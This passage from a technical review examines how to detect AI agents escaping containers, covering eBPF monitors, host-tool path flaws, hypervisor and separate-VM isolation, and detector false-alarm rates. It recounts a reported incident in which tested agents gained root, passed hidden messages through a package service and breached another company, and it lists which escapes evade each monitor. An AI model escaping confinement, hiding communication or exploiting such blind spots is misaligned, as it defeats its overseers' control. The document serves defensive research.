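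BPFence checks in advance whether the kernel can carry out the response a policy requires. It treats events at LSM hooks as *controllable* and those at tracepoints or kprobes as only *observable*, and its compiler rejects any policy that would deny an event that is only observable. The same applies to deadlines, because if a policy requires a file to be closed within 30 seconds and it stays open, there is no operation to refuse.

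Tetragon's policy against setns kills the caller with a signal sent from a kprobe. Unlike a refusal at an LSM hook, this may let the call finish before the signal ends the process. That may not matter much for a read of a secret, since the process dies before it can use what it read, but a write to a host file may already have changed the file.

### Comparing BPFence with Falco and Tetragon

To compare the tools, *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* rewrites two Falco rules and two Tetragon policies for BPFence:

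| Original | Original response | BPFence version | Added policy that uses history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco: reading sensitive files | Alarm | Denies the read | Denies it only after the process has started a shell |
| Falco: writing to program directories | Alarm | Denies the write | Kills the process if it has started a shell |
| Tetragon: loading kernel modules | Log entry | Denies the load | Blocks later use of eBPF by a process that has loaded a module |
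| Tetragon: mounting filesystems | Log entry | Denies types often used in escapes | Blocks use of eBPF after a suspicious mount |

BPFence's versions are shorter, in one case 7 lines against about 50. In the tests, they blocked every attack and no harmless programs. Seven further case studies had the same result, except that one policy was meant only to raise an alarm. But each policy was tested on just one simulated attack and one harmless program. With so few trials, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the policies would avoid them on a working server, and weaker evidence that they would do so for an agent that runs thousands of different commands.

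BPFence also comes with a proof that its monitors never raise false alarms, meaning that they report a violation only when events break the policy as written. The proof doesn't guarantee that the policy is sensible. A harmless program that reads a login key, connects on port 22 and runs another program will break the example policy, so BPFence will kill it, and under the proof this doesn't count as a false alarm.

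If Falco's rule for sensitive files lacks an exception for a harmless program, somebody receives an unnecessary alert, but the same omission in a policy that blocks operations makes the program fail. Developers who want to turn an alert into a block should therefore run the policy in alert mode first and count how many harmless operations it would have stopped.

Six additional case studies use published exploits for kernel flaws that developers have since fixed. One policy stopped exploits for two flaws from 2026 because the exploits opened an unusual type of cryptographic socket and then ran a program with raised privileges. This supports the idea that one pattern can cover more than one bug, although both flaws were already public when the policy was tested.

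BPFence currently lacks two useful tests for namespace changes that Tetragon has. It can't check a single bit in a system call's flags, as a good setns rule should, and it can't filter by the caller's privileges. An operator who wants both the best namespace rule and a memory of past events would have to run both tools.

### What combination costs

Remembering events takes time and space. In BPFence's tests, a pair of calls to open and close a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without monitoring. A policy with one remembered event added 260 nanoseconds, and a policy with ten added 432, so each extra event added about 19. Finding the file's path took much longer, about 169 nanoseconds. On the web server nginx, a policy that combined two of the case studies reduced the number of requests per second by 5.5%. The paper quotes an independent study that measured nearly 10% for both Falco and Tetragon,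 but on a different workload, so the figures can't be used to rank the tools.

BPFence uses little memory because it stores only flags and deadlines, in fixed-size tables. The flags are enough for the monitor to stop the last step of a known sequence. CLARION needs gigabytes because it keeps the whole history, which an investigator can use to reconstruct a sequence that nobody anticipated.

The operator also has to decide how long an event should count. Under its login-key policy, BPFence keeps a process flagged until it exits. An agent's shell that read a key for a legitimate reason in the morning would still be flagged in the evening, so false alarms become more likely the longer a task runs. A time limit on the flag reduces false alarms, but an intruder can wait for it to expire.

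Detection also depends on whether BPFence is set to store history per process, container or namespace. Storing it per namespace would keep an operator from connecting a namespace change with a later file access, because the process would start with an empty history in the new namespace. Storing it per process can also miss connections between an agent's commands. BPFence passes a process's flags to its children, but an agent's controller may send each command into the container separately, so the commands are not each other's children. Storing history per cgroup would keep these commands together, as long as the processes stay in their cgroup.

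Searches over stored logs add delay. Splunk's rule runs once an hour and examines events that are 10 to 70 minutes old. Elastic's rule runs every five minutes. Both look for single events. A rule that looks for a sequence must also wait for the final stage, and by then the process may have finished its task.

Finally, the monitor has to record every stage. Lim and colleagues note that existing audit tools commonly lose records. If a monitor records each event with probability q, and losses are independent, it records all k stages of a sequence with probability qᵏ. When q is 95%, a three-stage rule has the records it needs only 86% of the time, compared with 95% for a single-event rule.

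An operator can limit these losses by using combinations of signals to rank alarms, not to decide whether to raise them. A process from an agent's container that is running in the host's mount namespace should raise an alarm even if it did no reconnaissance first. The monitor can record a lone setns call or the use of an unlisted file with a low score, then raise that score if the same process, a related process or the container does something else suspicious.

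## Which escapes trigger neither signal?

The namespace and file signals both depend on a contained process doing something forbidden itself, on the monitored machine, and on the kernel reporting it accurately. An escape can go unnoticed if a host program does the work on the container's behalf, the operator has already permitted the access, an attacker controls the kernel, or the process leaves over the network. All four kinds of escape leave traces, but mostly in records that a namespace or file monitor doesn't collect.

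### Host programs that act for a container

Containers depend on programs outside them. Docker, for example, runs on the host with administrator privileges when it copies files in and out of containers, attaches folders and unpacks archives. Some of the paths it follows run through directories that the container's processes can change. If one of those processes has placed a symbolic link on such a path, Docker may follow it to one of the host's files.

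A monitor would record a contained process creating a link in its own directory tree, and later Docker, a trusted host program, opening a host file. Both events are normal. The contained process never changes namespace, and the container's file policy doesn't apply to Docker. PACED's flow rule would probably permit the copy too, since it treats a host process writing into a container as benign.

*Bulkhead* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) explains that the kernel doesn't catch the mistake because it looks up paths for the container and the host through the same filesystem layer, even when their mount namespaces are separate. When a host program follows a path into a container, the kernel can't determine whether the file at the end belongs to the container or the host, so the program has to check. Researchers have proposed enforcing the boundary in the kernel, but Linux has not adopted their design.

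These flaws can occur while a tool prepares a container or after the container starts. In either case, the tool may never check where a path leads, or it may check and then look up the path again after it has changed. The second mistake is the same race that affects path-based rules in monitors.

Bulkhead is a system that uses a language model to search container tools for such flaws. It first summarizes published flaws as general patterns. It then traces how a path that a container controls reaches a privileged file operation in a tool's code, and the model judges whether the tool keeps the operation inside the boundary. Finally, Bulkhead tests each suspected flaw in isolation and confirms it only if the test actually breaches the boundary. Fan and colleagues ran it on 82 code repositories:

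| Type of project | Repositories | Functions examined | Suspected flaws | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container management tools | 38 | 130 | 10 | 8 |
| Toolkits and build tools | 31 | 122 | 18 | 11 |
| Sandboxes for AI agents | 13 | 19 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 82 | 271 | 35 | 20 |

The 20 confirmed flaws were in 18 projects. When the paper was written, three had numbers in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities, and the maintainers were still reviewing or fixing the rest. Fan and colleagues also count 47 flaws of this kind published over the past decade. They describe their 20 as 43% of that total, but the 47 don't include the new flaws, which make up about 30% of the 67 now known.

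The evidence about AI sandboxes is thinner than the paper suggests. The one confirmed case is in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, where a download request could follow a link and return files from outside the agent's workspace. But Fan and colleagues describe the server that follows the link as running in the sandbox. If so, the flaw breaches the workspace boundary but doesn't necessarily expose the host. They also cite two published flaws in other agent sandboxes.

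Their example from nerdctl, a container management tool, is a clearer escape. When several containers share a folder, a process in one of them can redirect a path inside it. If the operator then starts another container that uses this path, nerdctl can attach a host directory instead. The new container's processes would find the host's files at a path that the whitelist permits. A whitelist that identifies files by label, or by filesystem and inode number, might still catch the first read, but the container's processes may never read the file if the host tool copies it out itself.

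The most useful record for these cases is a log kept by the host program. For each request, it should give the container concerned, the path requested and the file that the program finally opened. A monitor could then apply this rule:

*Raise an alarm if a host program acting for container c opens a file f that is in neither root(c) nor shared(c).*

root(c) is the container's own directory tree, and shared(c) is the set of files the operator meant to share with the container. An eBPF program at an LSM hook can identify the opened file, but it can't easily determine which request the host program is serving. Docker also opens its own settings files, so it would stop working under a rule that always confined it to container directories.

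The log has to record the file that the program used, because it may differ from the file the program checked. Kubernetes developers fixed a 2017 flaw by checking a path and passing a reference to the checked file to the program that mounts it. That program turned the reference back into a path, which could change again before use. This second flaw was published in 2021, and a log of the check alone would not have revealed it.

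### Access that the operator has already granted

If an operator starts a container in one of the host's namespaces, there is no namespace change to detect. A recorded file whitelist may also already include a host folder that was mounted by mistake. The container's processes can then reach the host without doing anything the rules forbid.

Attackers can create such containers too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents obtained Kubernetes credentials and used them to create a pod (a group of containers that start together) in a connected cluster. The pod was privileged from the start and had access to the host's network, processes and filesystem. The agents later created pods in OpenAI's own systems with the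 host's files attached.

A monitor that accepts a new pod's initial state as legitimate will raise no alarm if the pod starts with more than it should have. The monitor should therefore compare that state with a separate statement of what this kind of container is allowed to have.

A configuration audit makes that comparison. For an agent's container, it can check whether the container:

- shares any namespace with the host;
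- has host folders attached other than the project folder;
- holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN or similarly broad capabilities;
- can reach the socket through which programs give orders to Docker or another container manager.

The container manager's socket is easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary file. A process that can write to it may be able to ask the manager for a new container with the host's files attached. Sharing a folder that contains the socket can therefore let a container get a host program to act for it.

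The audit should run whenever someone creates a container. At 16:35 UTC on July 19, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents created a pod with the host's files attached, and an entry at 17:11 records the deletion of agent-created pods. An hourly audit could have missed any pod that existed only during those 36 minutes. Kubernetes can check a pod's settings and refuse to create it, but the agents had obtained administrator rights over the cluster, which could have let them disable such a check. The log of requests to Kubernetes should therefore go to a system that the cluster's administrators can't alter.

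### A kernel that the attacker controls

The setns tracers, /proc checks and LSM hooks all depend on the kernel. An attacker who gains control of it can change the namespace identifiers it reports, disable the monitor's eBPF programs or delete events before the monitor reads them. The operator then can't conclude from the absence of an alarm that no escape has occurred.

OpenAI's agents also escaped through the kernel. On July 19, they found a recently published flaw in their machine's kernel, adapted an existing exploit and gained root access to the machine outside their container. OpenAI's timeline describes this as root in the "initial namespace", meaning the host's. A periodic check of /proc might have caught the escape, provided the agents hadn't tampered with what the kernel reported. A kernel exploit may therefore trigger a signal, but the operator can't rely on that.

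A different alarm started OpenAI's investigation. At 12:03 that day, almost four hours before the kernel escape, a monitoring tool reported unusual requests to the company's identity services. The agents later read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began to stop the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than an hour and a half after the agents gained control of the machine.

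An operator can limit the damage by sending each event to another computer immediately. Someone who takes over the kernel can falsify later events but can't erase those already sent. To keep monitoring after the takeover, the operator needs a monitor that runs outside that kernel.

### Watching files from the hypervisor

Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor, described in *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection*. It runs outside the virtual machine that holds the containers, with help from the hypervisor (the program that divides the hardware among virtual machines). An attacker who escapes from a container and takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the monitor.

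From outside, the monitor can read the virtual machine's memory but gets no ready-made list of file accesses. It makes use of a small object that the Linux kernel keeps in memory for each file in use, which includes a count that rises when a program opens the file. The method works as follows:

1. Before the container starts, a helper program opens each file on a list and has the kernel place the files' objects on separate pages of memory.
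2. The monitor restricts access to those pages, so the processor interrupts the virtual machine whenever something touches them.
3. If a file's count has risen, the monitor finds the process responsible in the virtual machine's memory, including its name and namespaces.
4. If the policy doesn't permit the access, the monitor makes the system call return an error.

Earlier systems interrupted the virtual machine at every file operation, or at accesses to unrelated files that shared a page with a monitored one. Keeping the objects on separate pages avoids most of this work:

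| Measurement | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in blocks of 2,048 KB | 62.72 MB/s | 61.69 MB/s |
| Starting a container, 500 files on the list | 550 ms | About 557 ms |
| Copying memory | 5,340 MB/s | 5,311 MB/s |
| Extra memory for 500 files | None | 96 KB |

Reading and writing speeds differed by less than 2% across all block sizes. But the containers were already in a virtual machine before monitoring began, so the figures exclude the overhead of moving them there. The speed test also probably used files that weren't on the list, and the method is designed not to slow those down. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that frequent reads of monitored files would add more overhead.

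In the tests, the monitor blocked changes to a web page and a login program inside a container, and access to the runc program outside it. These tests show that the method works, but there were too few to estimate how often it would miss an attack. The monitor protects only listed files, and it requires changes to the virtual machine's kernel and the container image.

An attacker who controls the kernel might give a hostile process the identity of a permitted one, and the monitor would read the false identity from memory. Tan and colleagues' system makes the kernel's code unwritable, but a process's name and namespaces are data, which the kernel must be able to change. Their claim that an attacker who controls the virtual machine has no way to tamper with the kernel is therefore too strong.

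### Airlock: policy in a separate virtual machine

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating everything in the agent's virtual machine as untrusted, including its kernel. It runs the agent in one virtual machine and the policy checks in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system.

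The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. It has one channel for network requests and one for files, and both lead to the Airlock machine, which checks each request and carries it out if the policy permits. If the agent takes over its own kernel, it can send any request, but the Airlock machine applies the same rules to those requests. The agent also never holds real passwords or access keys, only substitutes that the Airlock machine replaces with the real ones in requests to approved services.

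Airlock also guards against misdirected paths. Its file service looks up each path within the directory it exports to the agent and doesn't follow symbolic links out of that directory. Many of the tools that Fan and colleagues examined lack this check.

Airlock also logs every file request and connection, condensing parts of the log to save space. It sends the entries to a remote service that can add records but never change them. A new encrypted web connection must wait until its record reaches that service. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine as well, earlier entries survive, although the last few seconds of file accesses and some other network records may be lost.

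Abdollahi and colleagues measured the cost on 12 agent tasks, running each six times. Local work took 33% longer, but the whole task took only 7% longer, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model:

| Average per task | Ordinary setup | Airlock | Airlock with remote log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from request to answer | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 95.0 s |

These times are approximate because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the tests used a small computer that imitates them in software. The slowdown also varies by task. The paper's summary reports a loss of less than 15% in filesystem performance, but small writes forced to disk one at a time took 2.5 times as long, which could slow an agent that works with a database.

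Airlock does not cover denial of service, physical attacks or every hidden channel between the agent and the host. It also does not guarantee protection against "misuse of authorized remote services". Abdollahi and colleagues cite OpenAI's incident as a reason to build Airlock, yet the agents in that incident reached the internet by misusing a service they were allowed to contact.

### Leaving through a permitted service

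OpenAI ran each evaluation in an isolated container without direct internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so their containers could reach Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI's technical report confirms that previously unknown flaws in Artifactory became the agents' main route to the public internet.

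A namespace monitor detects nothing in such a case, because a process can send a network request without changing namespace. A file whitelist on the agent's machine doesn't cover files on another machine. The network whitelist permitted the request's destination, and the forbidden connection started from Artifactory, outside the container.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws the general lesson that a whitelist extends a container's reach to whatever its permitted services can reach, if the container can take them over. Write N(c) for the services that container c may contact, and T(c) for those among them that it can take over or misuse. Its effective reach is then:

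*E(c) = N(c) ∪ the reach of every service in T(c)*

If N(c) contains only a package service and that service can contact the whole internet, a single flaw in the service can let the container do the same. An operator who reviews only N(c) will miss this risk because the one entry looks harmless.

GitLab, a company that makes software development tools, describes the escape as taking about an hour. OpenAI's report, published two weeks later, shows a much longer history:

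| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents in Artifactory |
| May 26 | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights in Artifactory |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports a scan of the internal network; responders advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find the compromise and take Artifactory offline |
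| July 6 | A rebuilt Artifactory comes online with new restrictions |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |

The new restrictions lasted less than two days. On July 9, agents also gained root access to the virtual machine that held their sandbox. This was a container escape in the ordinary sense, and a namespace monitor on that machine might have detected it. One of these agents then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

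Reaching the internet is not a container escape as defined here, because a process can do so without gaining access to the host or another container. The operator still has the same problem, since the container was supposed to confine the agent's actions.

Network records and the service's own logs are the best evidence for this kind of exit. GitLab points out that a package service for automated builds has very regular traffic, mostly short connections and small, successful downloads. It suggests alarms for long connections, bulk outbound transfers, repeated requests for nonexistent packages, and any use of administrative functions. OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another by creating folders in Artifactory. A download client has no need to create folders, so an alarm on such writes could have revealed this.

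GitLab also recommends blocking the service's administrative functions and limiting its outbound connections to the package sources it needs. Limiting connections helps even if the service has an unknown flaw, as long as something outside the service enforces the limit.

The June 27 alert shows that a correct alarm may not be enough. Responders traced it to agents using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

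### Can a shared kernel be the boundary?

A single kernel flaw can defeat both a container's isolation and its monitor, which is the strongest reason to stop relying on a shared kernel. Suppose an attack gets through the isolation once in 100 attempts, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed, but if the same flaw causes both, one in 100 does. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why OpenAI now calls for independent controls. After the incident, it required every workload in the affected environment to run in a micro VM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly.

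The argument for keeping detection is that a separate kernel solves only part of the problem. A virtual machine would not have fixed Artifactory, and it doesn't stop an operator from sharing the wrong folder. Virtual machines also have flaws. Baviskar and colleagues describe an automated testing tool that found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, two programs that run virtual machines. They conclude that structural isolation gives the strongest guarantees but can require new designs and special hardware, whereas runtime detection can respond to new threats but causes false alarms and constant overhead.

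Configurations and repairs also deteriorate. Fan and colleagues describe a race condition in how folders are mounted. Developers fixed it after it was disclosed as a 2019 vulnerability, but a later repair for a 2021 flaw reintroduced it. It then went undetected until it was disclosed under a 2023 vulnerability number. An operator who had checked the system after the first repair would have had good reason to think it was safe.

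For agents that run untrusted code, the better choice is a separate kernel with monitoring around it. The namespace and file signals remain worth collecting inside the virtual machine, where they can give early warning that an agent has left its container. The other records cover what those signals miss:

| Kind of escape | Namespace change | File whitelist | Configuration audit | Log of the host program or service | Network records | Monitor outside the shared kernel |
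|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host program acts for the container | No | Only if the container later opens the host file and the whitelist doesn't rely on its path | Can find risky shared folders | Yes, if it records the file finally opened | Rarely | Only for files it watches |
| The operator or an attacker configured the access | No | No, if the whitelist includes the access | Yes | Can show who created the container | Rarely | Only if its policy is stricter than the container's |
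| The attacker controls the kernel | Unreliable | Unreliable | Can find an outdated kernel beforehand | Only for actions on other systems | Yes, if another machine collects them | Yes, within its policy |
| The process leaves through a permitted service | No | No | Can list what each service can reach | Yes | Yes | Can record the connection, but may not recognize the misuse |

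## How accurate are these signals when the contained process is an AI agent?

No published test seems to have measured how often namespace or file alarms detect an AI agent escaping its container, or how often they go off during an agent's normal work. The closest evidence comes from small tests on ordinary containers and one large study of agents that did harm inside their containers. Operators who use these results also have to consider how rare escapes are.

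### The share of alarms that are real

A session is one run of an agent on a task, from the start of its container to the end. Let p be the share of sessions that include an escape, D the share of those sessions in which the monitor raises an alarm (the detection rate), and F the share of harmless sessions in which it raises one (the false-alarm rate). The share of alarms that are real is then:

*pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)*

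Suppose one session in 10,000 includes an escape and the monitor detects 99% of them. These numbers are invented. In a million sessions there are 100 escapes, and the monitor detects 99:

| False-alarm rate F | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | About half |

Raising D to 100% would add one real alarm and leave the last column almost unchanged. Because attacks are rare, a detector's usefulness depends mostly on its false-alarm rate. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about intrusion detection in general.

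If F is 1%, an operator who runs 10,000 sessions a day would get about 100 false alarms and one real alarm. At ten minutes each, investigating them would take nearly 17 hours a day, and people who do this work soon stop looking carefully.

The share of sessions that include an escape, p, depends on the task. Agents that fix web pages may never escape, whereas agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped at least twice in July 2026. If one session in 100 included an escape, half the alarms would be real even with a false-alarm rate, F, of 1%. The same monitor could therefore be useful in a security test but close to useless on routine coding.

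### Tests on ordinary containers

*eBPF-PATROL* (November 2025) reports a test of a monitor against four kinds of attack: a shell that connects out to the attacker's machine, an escape attempt through a published kernel flaw, misuse of the debugging call ptrace, and reading sensitive files. The monitor detected and blocked all four. A harmless diagnostic script that used ptrace caused one false alarm, which the researchers fixed by adjusting the policy.

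The researchers attribute the lack of other false alarms to the design of their rules, which matched nothing harmless during the test. The zeros therefore mainly show that the rules suited the test programs. The paper doesn't give the number of harmless runs, so readers can't calculate F from it. Four detections in four attempts are also weak evidence about D. Even if the researchers had chosen the attacks at random, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level.

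The rule that caught the escape attempt checks one system call, *fsconfig*, for arguments that resemble known exploits. It could miss an escape that used a different call, and its catching this attempt doesn't test detection from namespace changes or whitelist violations.

The survey by Baviskar and colleagues reports a more impressive figure, an AUC of 99.97% for one model. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless run. Guessing would give 50%. But AUC averages over every possible alarm threshold, and an operator has to pick one. Two imaginary detectors show the difference this can make:

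| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| How it ranks attacks | All of them above 99.97% of harmless runs, but below the other 0.03% | 97% of them above every harmless run, and the other 3% above 99% of harmless runs |
| AUC | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Best threshold | Detects every attack, with F at 0.03% | Detects 97% of attacks, with no false alarms |
| Share of alarms that are real, if p is 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 | All |

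PACED's near-perfect accuracy leaves the same question open. Baviskar and colleagues also report a lack of representative data. This is a bigger problem than the choice of statistic, because a false-alarm rate measured on one type of workload may not hold for another.

### What agents do that servers don't

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, contrasts AI agents with Kubernetes controllers, whose behavior follows from code that people can review. A coding agent opens shells, installs packages, and runs programs it has written. Rules designed for servers treat several of these actions as signs of an intrusion. One sample policy in *eBPF-PATROL* blocks any known shell or network tool from starting, which would stop most coding agents at their first command.

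The best figures on ordinary agent behavior come from King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They logged system calls in 1,225 harmless agent sessions, among others:

| System call | Typical (median) harmless session | Busiest 1% of harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| execve (run a program) | 7 | 63 or more |
| clone (start a process or thread) | 30 | 420 or more |
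| connect (open a connection) | 29 | 259 or more |
| openat (open a file) | 633 | 7,652 or more |

These were short sessions, with a default time limit of three minutes. An agent that works for hours will probably open many more files, and each one is a chance for a false alarm. If each opening has a probability f of violating the whitelist although it is harmless, and the session has n openings, then:

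*F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

To keep F at 1% in the typical session, f must be about 1 in 63,000. With the same whitelist, F would be about 11% in a session with 7,652 openings. This calculation treats the openings as independent, which they aren't, because a program that opens one unlisted file often opens it again. The real increase would probably be smaller, but long sessions will still produce more false alarms than short ones. Brief tests can therefore underestimate how many false alarms a whitelist will produce in use.

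A fixed whitelist suits an agent badly because the agent's tasks change. The operator can list what current tasks need, as Falco's exception lists and learned profiles do for servers, but a later task may need a different compiler or library.

Agents can also create namespaces legitimately. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) had to allow for agents that launch Docker containers to isolate parts of their own work. Each launch normally creates several namespaces, so a rule that raises an alarm at any namespace change would flag every launch, as it would a browser's sandbox.

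A narrower rule, which raises an alarm only when a process from the container enters a namespace of the host or of another container, should produce far fewer false alarms. A coding agent may open thousands of files in a session, but it has hardly any reason to enter the host's mount namespace. For agents, the namespace signal therefore probably has a lower false-alarm rate than the file signal, though nobody seems to have measured either.

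### A study of 4,047 agent sessions

King and colleagues ran claude-haiku-4-5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in a fresh Docker container for each session. They used the logging tool strace to record 15 kinds of system call by the agent and its child processes, about 3,500 events per session. They also saved the agent's conversation and its tool descriptions.

Many of the sessions contained an attack. Some used real third-party tools that the researchers had altered, for example to read credentials secretly and send them away. In others, the researchers placed harmful instructions in a file, a web page or the agent's stored memory, or had the user ask for something harmful under a harmless pretext. The researchers then labeled each session according to what happened:

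| Type of session | Number | How the study counted it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,225 | Harmless |
| Attack present, and its expected effect appeared in the records | 1,358 | Malicious |
| Attack present, but the agent never used the altered tool or content | 1,002 | Harmless |
| Attack ran, but was of a kind that leaves no trace in these records | 66 | Harmless |
| Attack ran, but its expected effect didn't appear | 396 | Left out |

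None of these labels means "escape". An agent that reads a password in its own container and sends it out over a permitted connection is malicious, but it hasn't left the container. Pirch and colleagues found the same distinction when they tested NemoClaw, a product that runs an entire agent inside a container. Eleven of their 16 attacks succeeded, including one that read another user's data.

The study also doesn't test the namespace signal. The 15 logged calls include clone, whose arguments can request new namespaces, but not setns or unshare. The numerical detectors only count how often each call occurs, so they ignore those arguments. No detector compares a process's namespaces with a record of the ones it should be in. King and colleagues explicitly leave containment out of their study and rely on fake credentials and fake destinations to prevent real harm.

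They had good reason not to rely on the container for that. They cite a March 2026 report by Marchand and colleagues that frontier models could escape from containers with weaknesses such as misconfiguration, and newer models have appeared since.

The study's detection rates therefore can't serve as D for escapes. Its harmless sessions are more useful because they show how often a rule would trigger while an agent works normally.

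### Falco's rules on agent sessions

King and colleagues adapted Falco's default rules to their logs. They ported every rule whose inputs the logs contained and left out those that depend on cloud services, Kubernetes records, kernel modules or a process's capabilities. They can't have ported the setns and unshare rules discussed earlier, because the logs contain neither call.

At least one ported rule fired in every session, harmless or malicious. D and F were both 100%, and with those values the formula reduces to p, so an alarm would tell the operator nothing. The rates for individual rules show why:

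| Ported rule | Harmless sessions in which it fired | Malicious sessions in which it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| Running a shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Connecting to an unusual port | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Connecting to an address reserved for documentation | 0% | 2.7% |

In normal operation, the Claude program starts a shell to run commands and writes hidden temporary files. Only the rules about network connections distinguished the two groups even slightly. The last of these rules worked only because the simulated stolen data was sent to reserved addresses, which a real attacker would have no reason to use.

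The researchers also tried scoring how suspicious a session was by counting how many different rules fired in it. The score's AUROC was 0.565 when they divided the sessions at random and 0.572 when they grouped them by type of attack, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across attack types, it ranged from 0.42 for attacks that try to persist or falsify logs to 0.78 for attacks that exhaust the machine's resources.

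These results are strong evidence against treating every alarm from untuned server rules as a sign that an agent is malicious, but weaker evidence about Falco itself. The rule for sensitive files apparently fired because the Claude program opens /etc/passwd and /etc/nsswitch.conf while loading libraries. Ordinary server programs do that too, so a rule that flagged it would be useless on servers as well. The ported rule is therefore probably broader than Falco's. King and colleagues also count about 100 rules in the default file, far more than the 25 that Falco's overview lists as stable. Falco's maintainers expect users to tune the rules, but this test used them untuned.

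An operator could repeat the test more fairly by running Falco itself beside an agent container, first with only the stable rules and then with local exceptions. Adding the setns rule would also let the operator measure the missing false-alarm rate for the namespace signal.

### Detectors trained on agent sessions

The same logs were much more informative when King and colleagues trained detectors on them. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, used counts such as the number of files opened. The researchers also fine-tuned small language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to judge a summary of each log. They tested each detector on types of attack it had trained on and on types it hadn't:

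| Detector | Evidence | AUROC, familiar types | AUROC, unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | System calls | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| XGBoost | System calls, conversation and tool descriptions | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | System calls | 0.977 | 0.922 |

The results for unfamiliar types are the better guide to future attacks, but Llama's score on them depended partly on details of the experiment. When the researchers replaced most network addresses and temporary file names with placeholders and retrained the model, its AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.759. The original summaries could include the reserved addresses used for the simulated thefts, so the model may have learned to recognize them.

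For attacks that used altered tools, the study also gives detection and false-alarm rates, so the formula can be applied. Here Llama judged 731 malicious and 1,140 other sessions, all involving familiar types of attack. The last three columns show what share of its alarms would be real for different values of p, if malicious sessions stood in for escapes:

| D | F | If 39% are malicious, as in this test | If 1 in 100 is | If 1 in 10,000 is |
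|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.2% | 0.88% | 98% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 98.1% | 2.6% | 96% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 99.3% | 4.91% | 93% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 9.91% | 87% | 9% | 0.1% |

A detector that does very well in the test would produce more than 100 alarms for each real one if malicious sessions were as rare as in the opening example. The most cautious setting in the table has the lowest detection rate, but it would be the most useful for routine work. A general-purpose language model, used without further training, did much worse at strict settings. It detected 73.2% of these attacks with F at 7.3%, but only 0.7% when F had to stay below 5%, because it gave so many sessions the same score.

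Two features of the study probably make the trained detectors look better than they would in use. For most of this table, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same sessions they used to measure the results. They also defined many attacks as successful when particular system calls appeared in the log, then tested whether detectors could find those attacks from the same log. For 70 of the 141 attack designs, such log evidence was the only test of success. The main results exclude attacks that ran without leaving the expected trace, though these might be exactly the kind that a monitor misses. When the researchers counted these attacks as malicious, AUROC for unfamiliar attack types fell by at most 0.045, so excluding them doesn't explain most of the result.

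The large differences between harmless and malicious logs also came from a small number of extreme sessions. The median number of programs run was 7 in both groups, but the busiest 1% of malicious sessions each ran more than 23,000. Attacks that start programs in a loop to exhaust the machine would produce such numbers. An escape can take a single setns call, which wouldn't stand out in these counts, so the monitor has to examine what the call did.

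### Changing the agent program

An operator who has tuned a monitor for one agent may later replace the agent. King and colleagues tested this case by applying detectors trained on the Claude sessions to 592 sessions of a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, running in a small agent program they wrote.

XGBoost kept an AUROC of 0.842 and Llama 0.849, but TabPFN fell to 0.662. The researchers traced most of TabPFN's failure to one measurement, the number of files under /tmp. The Claude program put files there in every session, while the new program kept its intermediate results in memory and left /tmp unused in 57% of sessions.

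A file whitelist can fail in the same way. If the operator recorded it with an agent that stores its temporary files in /tmp, a replacement that stores them in its home directory will violate the whitelist in every session. Permissions that only the old program needed will also stay on the list unnoticed. The operator should record a new whitelist whenever the agent program changes and compare it with the old one. An update to the same program can have a similar effect, as the runc update apparently did for Falco's users.

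### ClawLess

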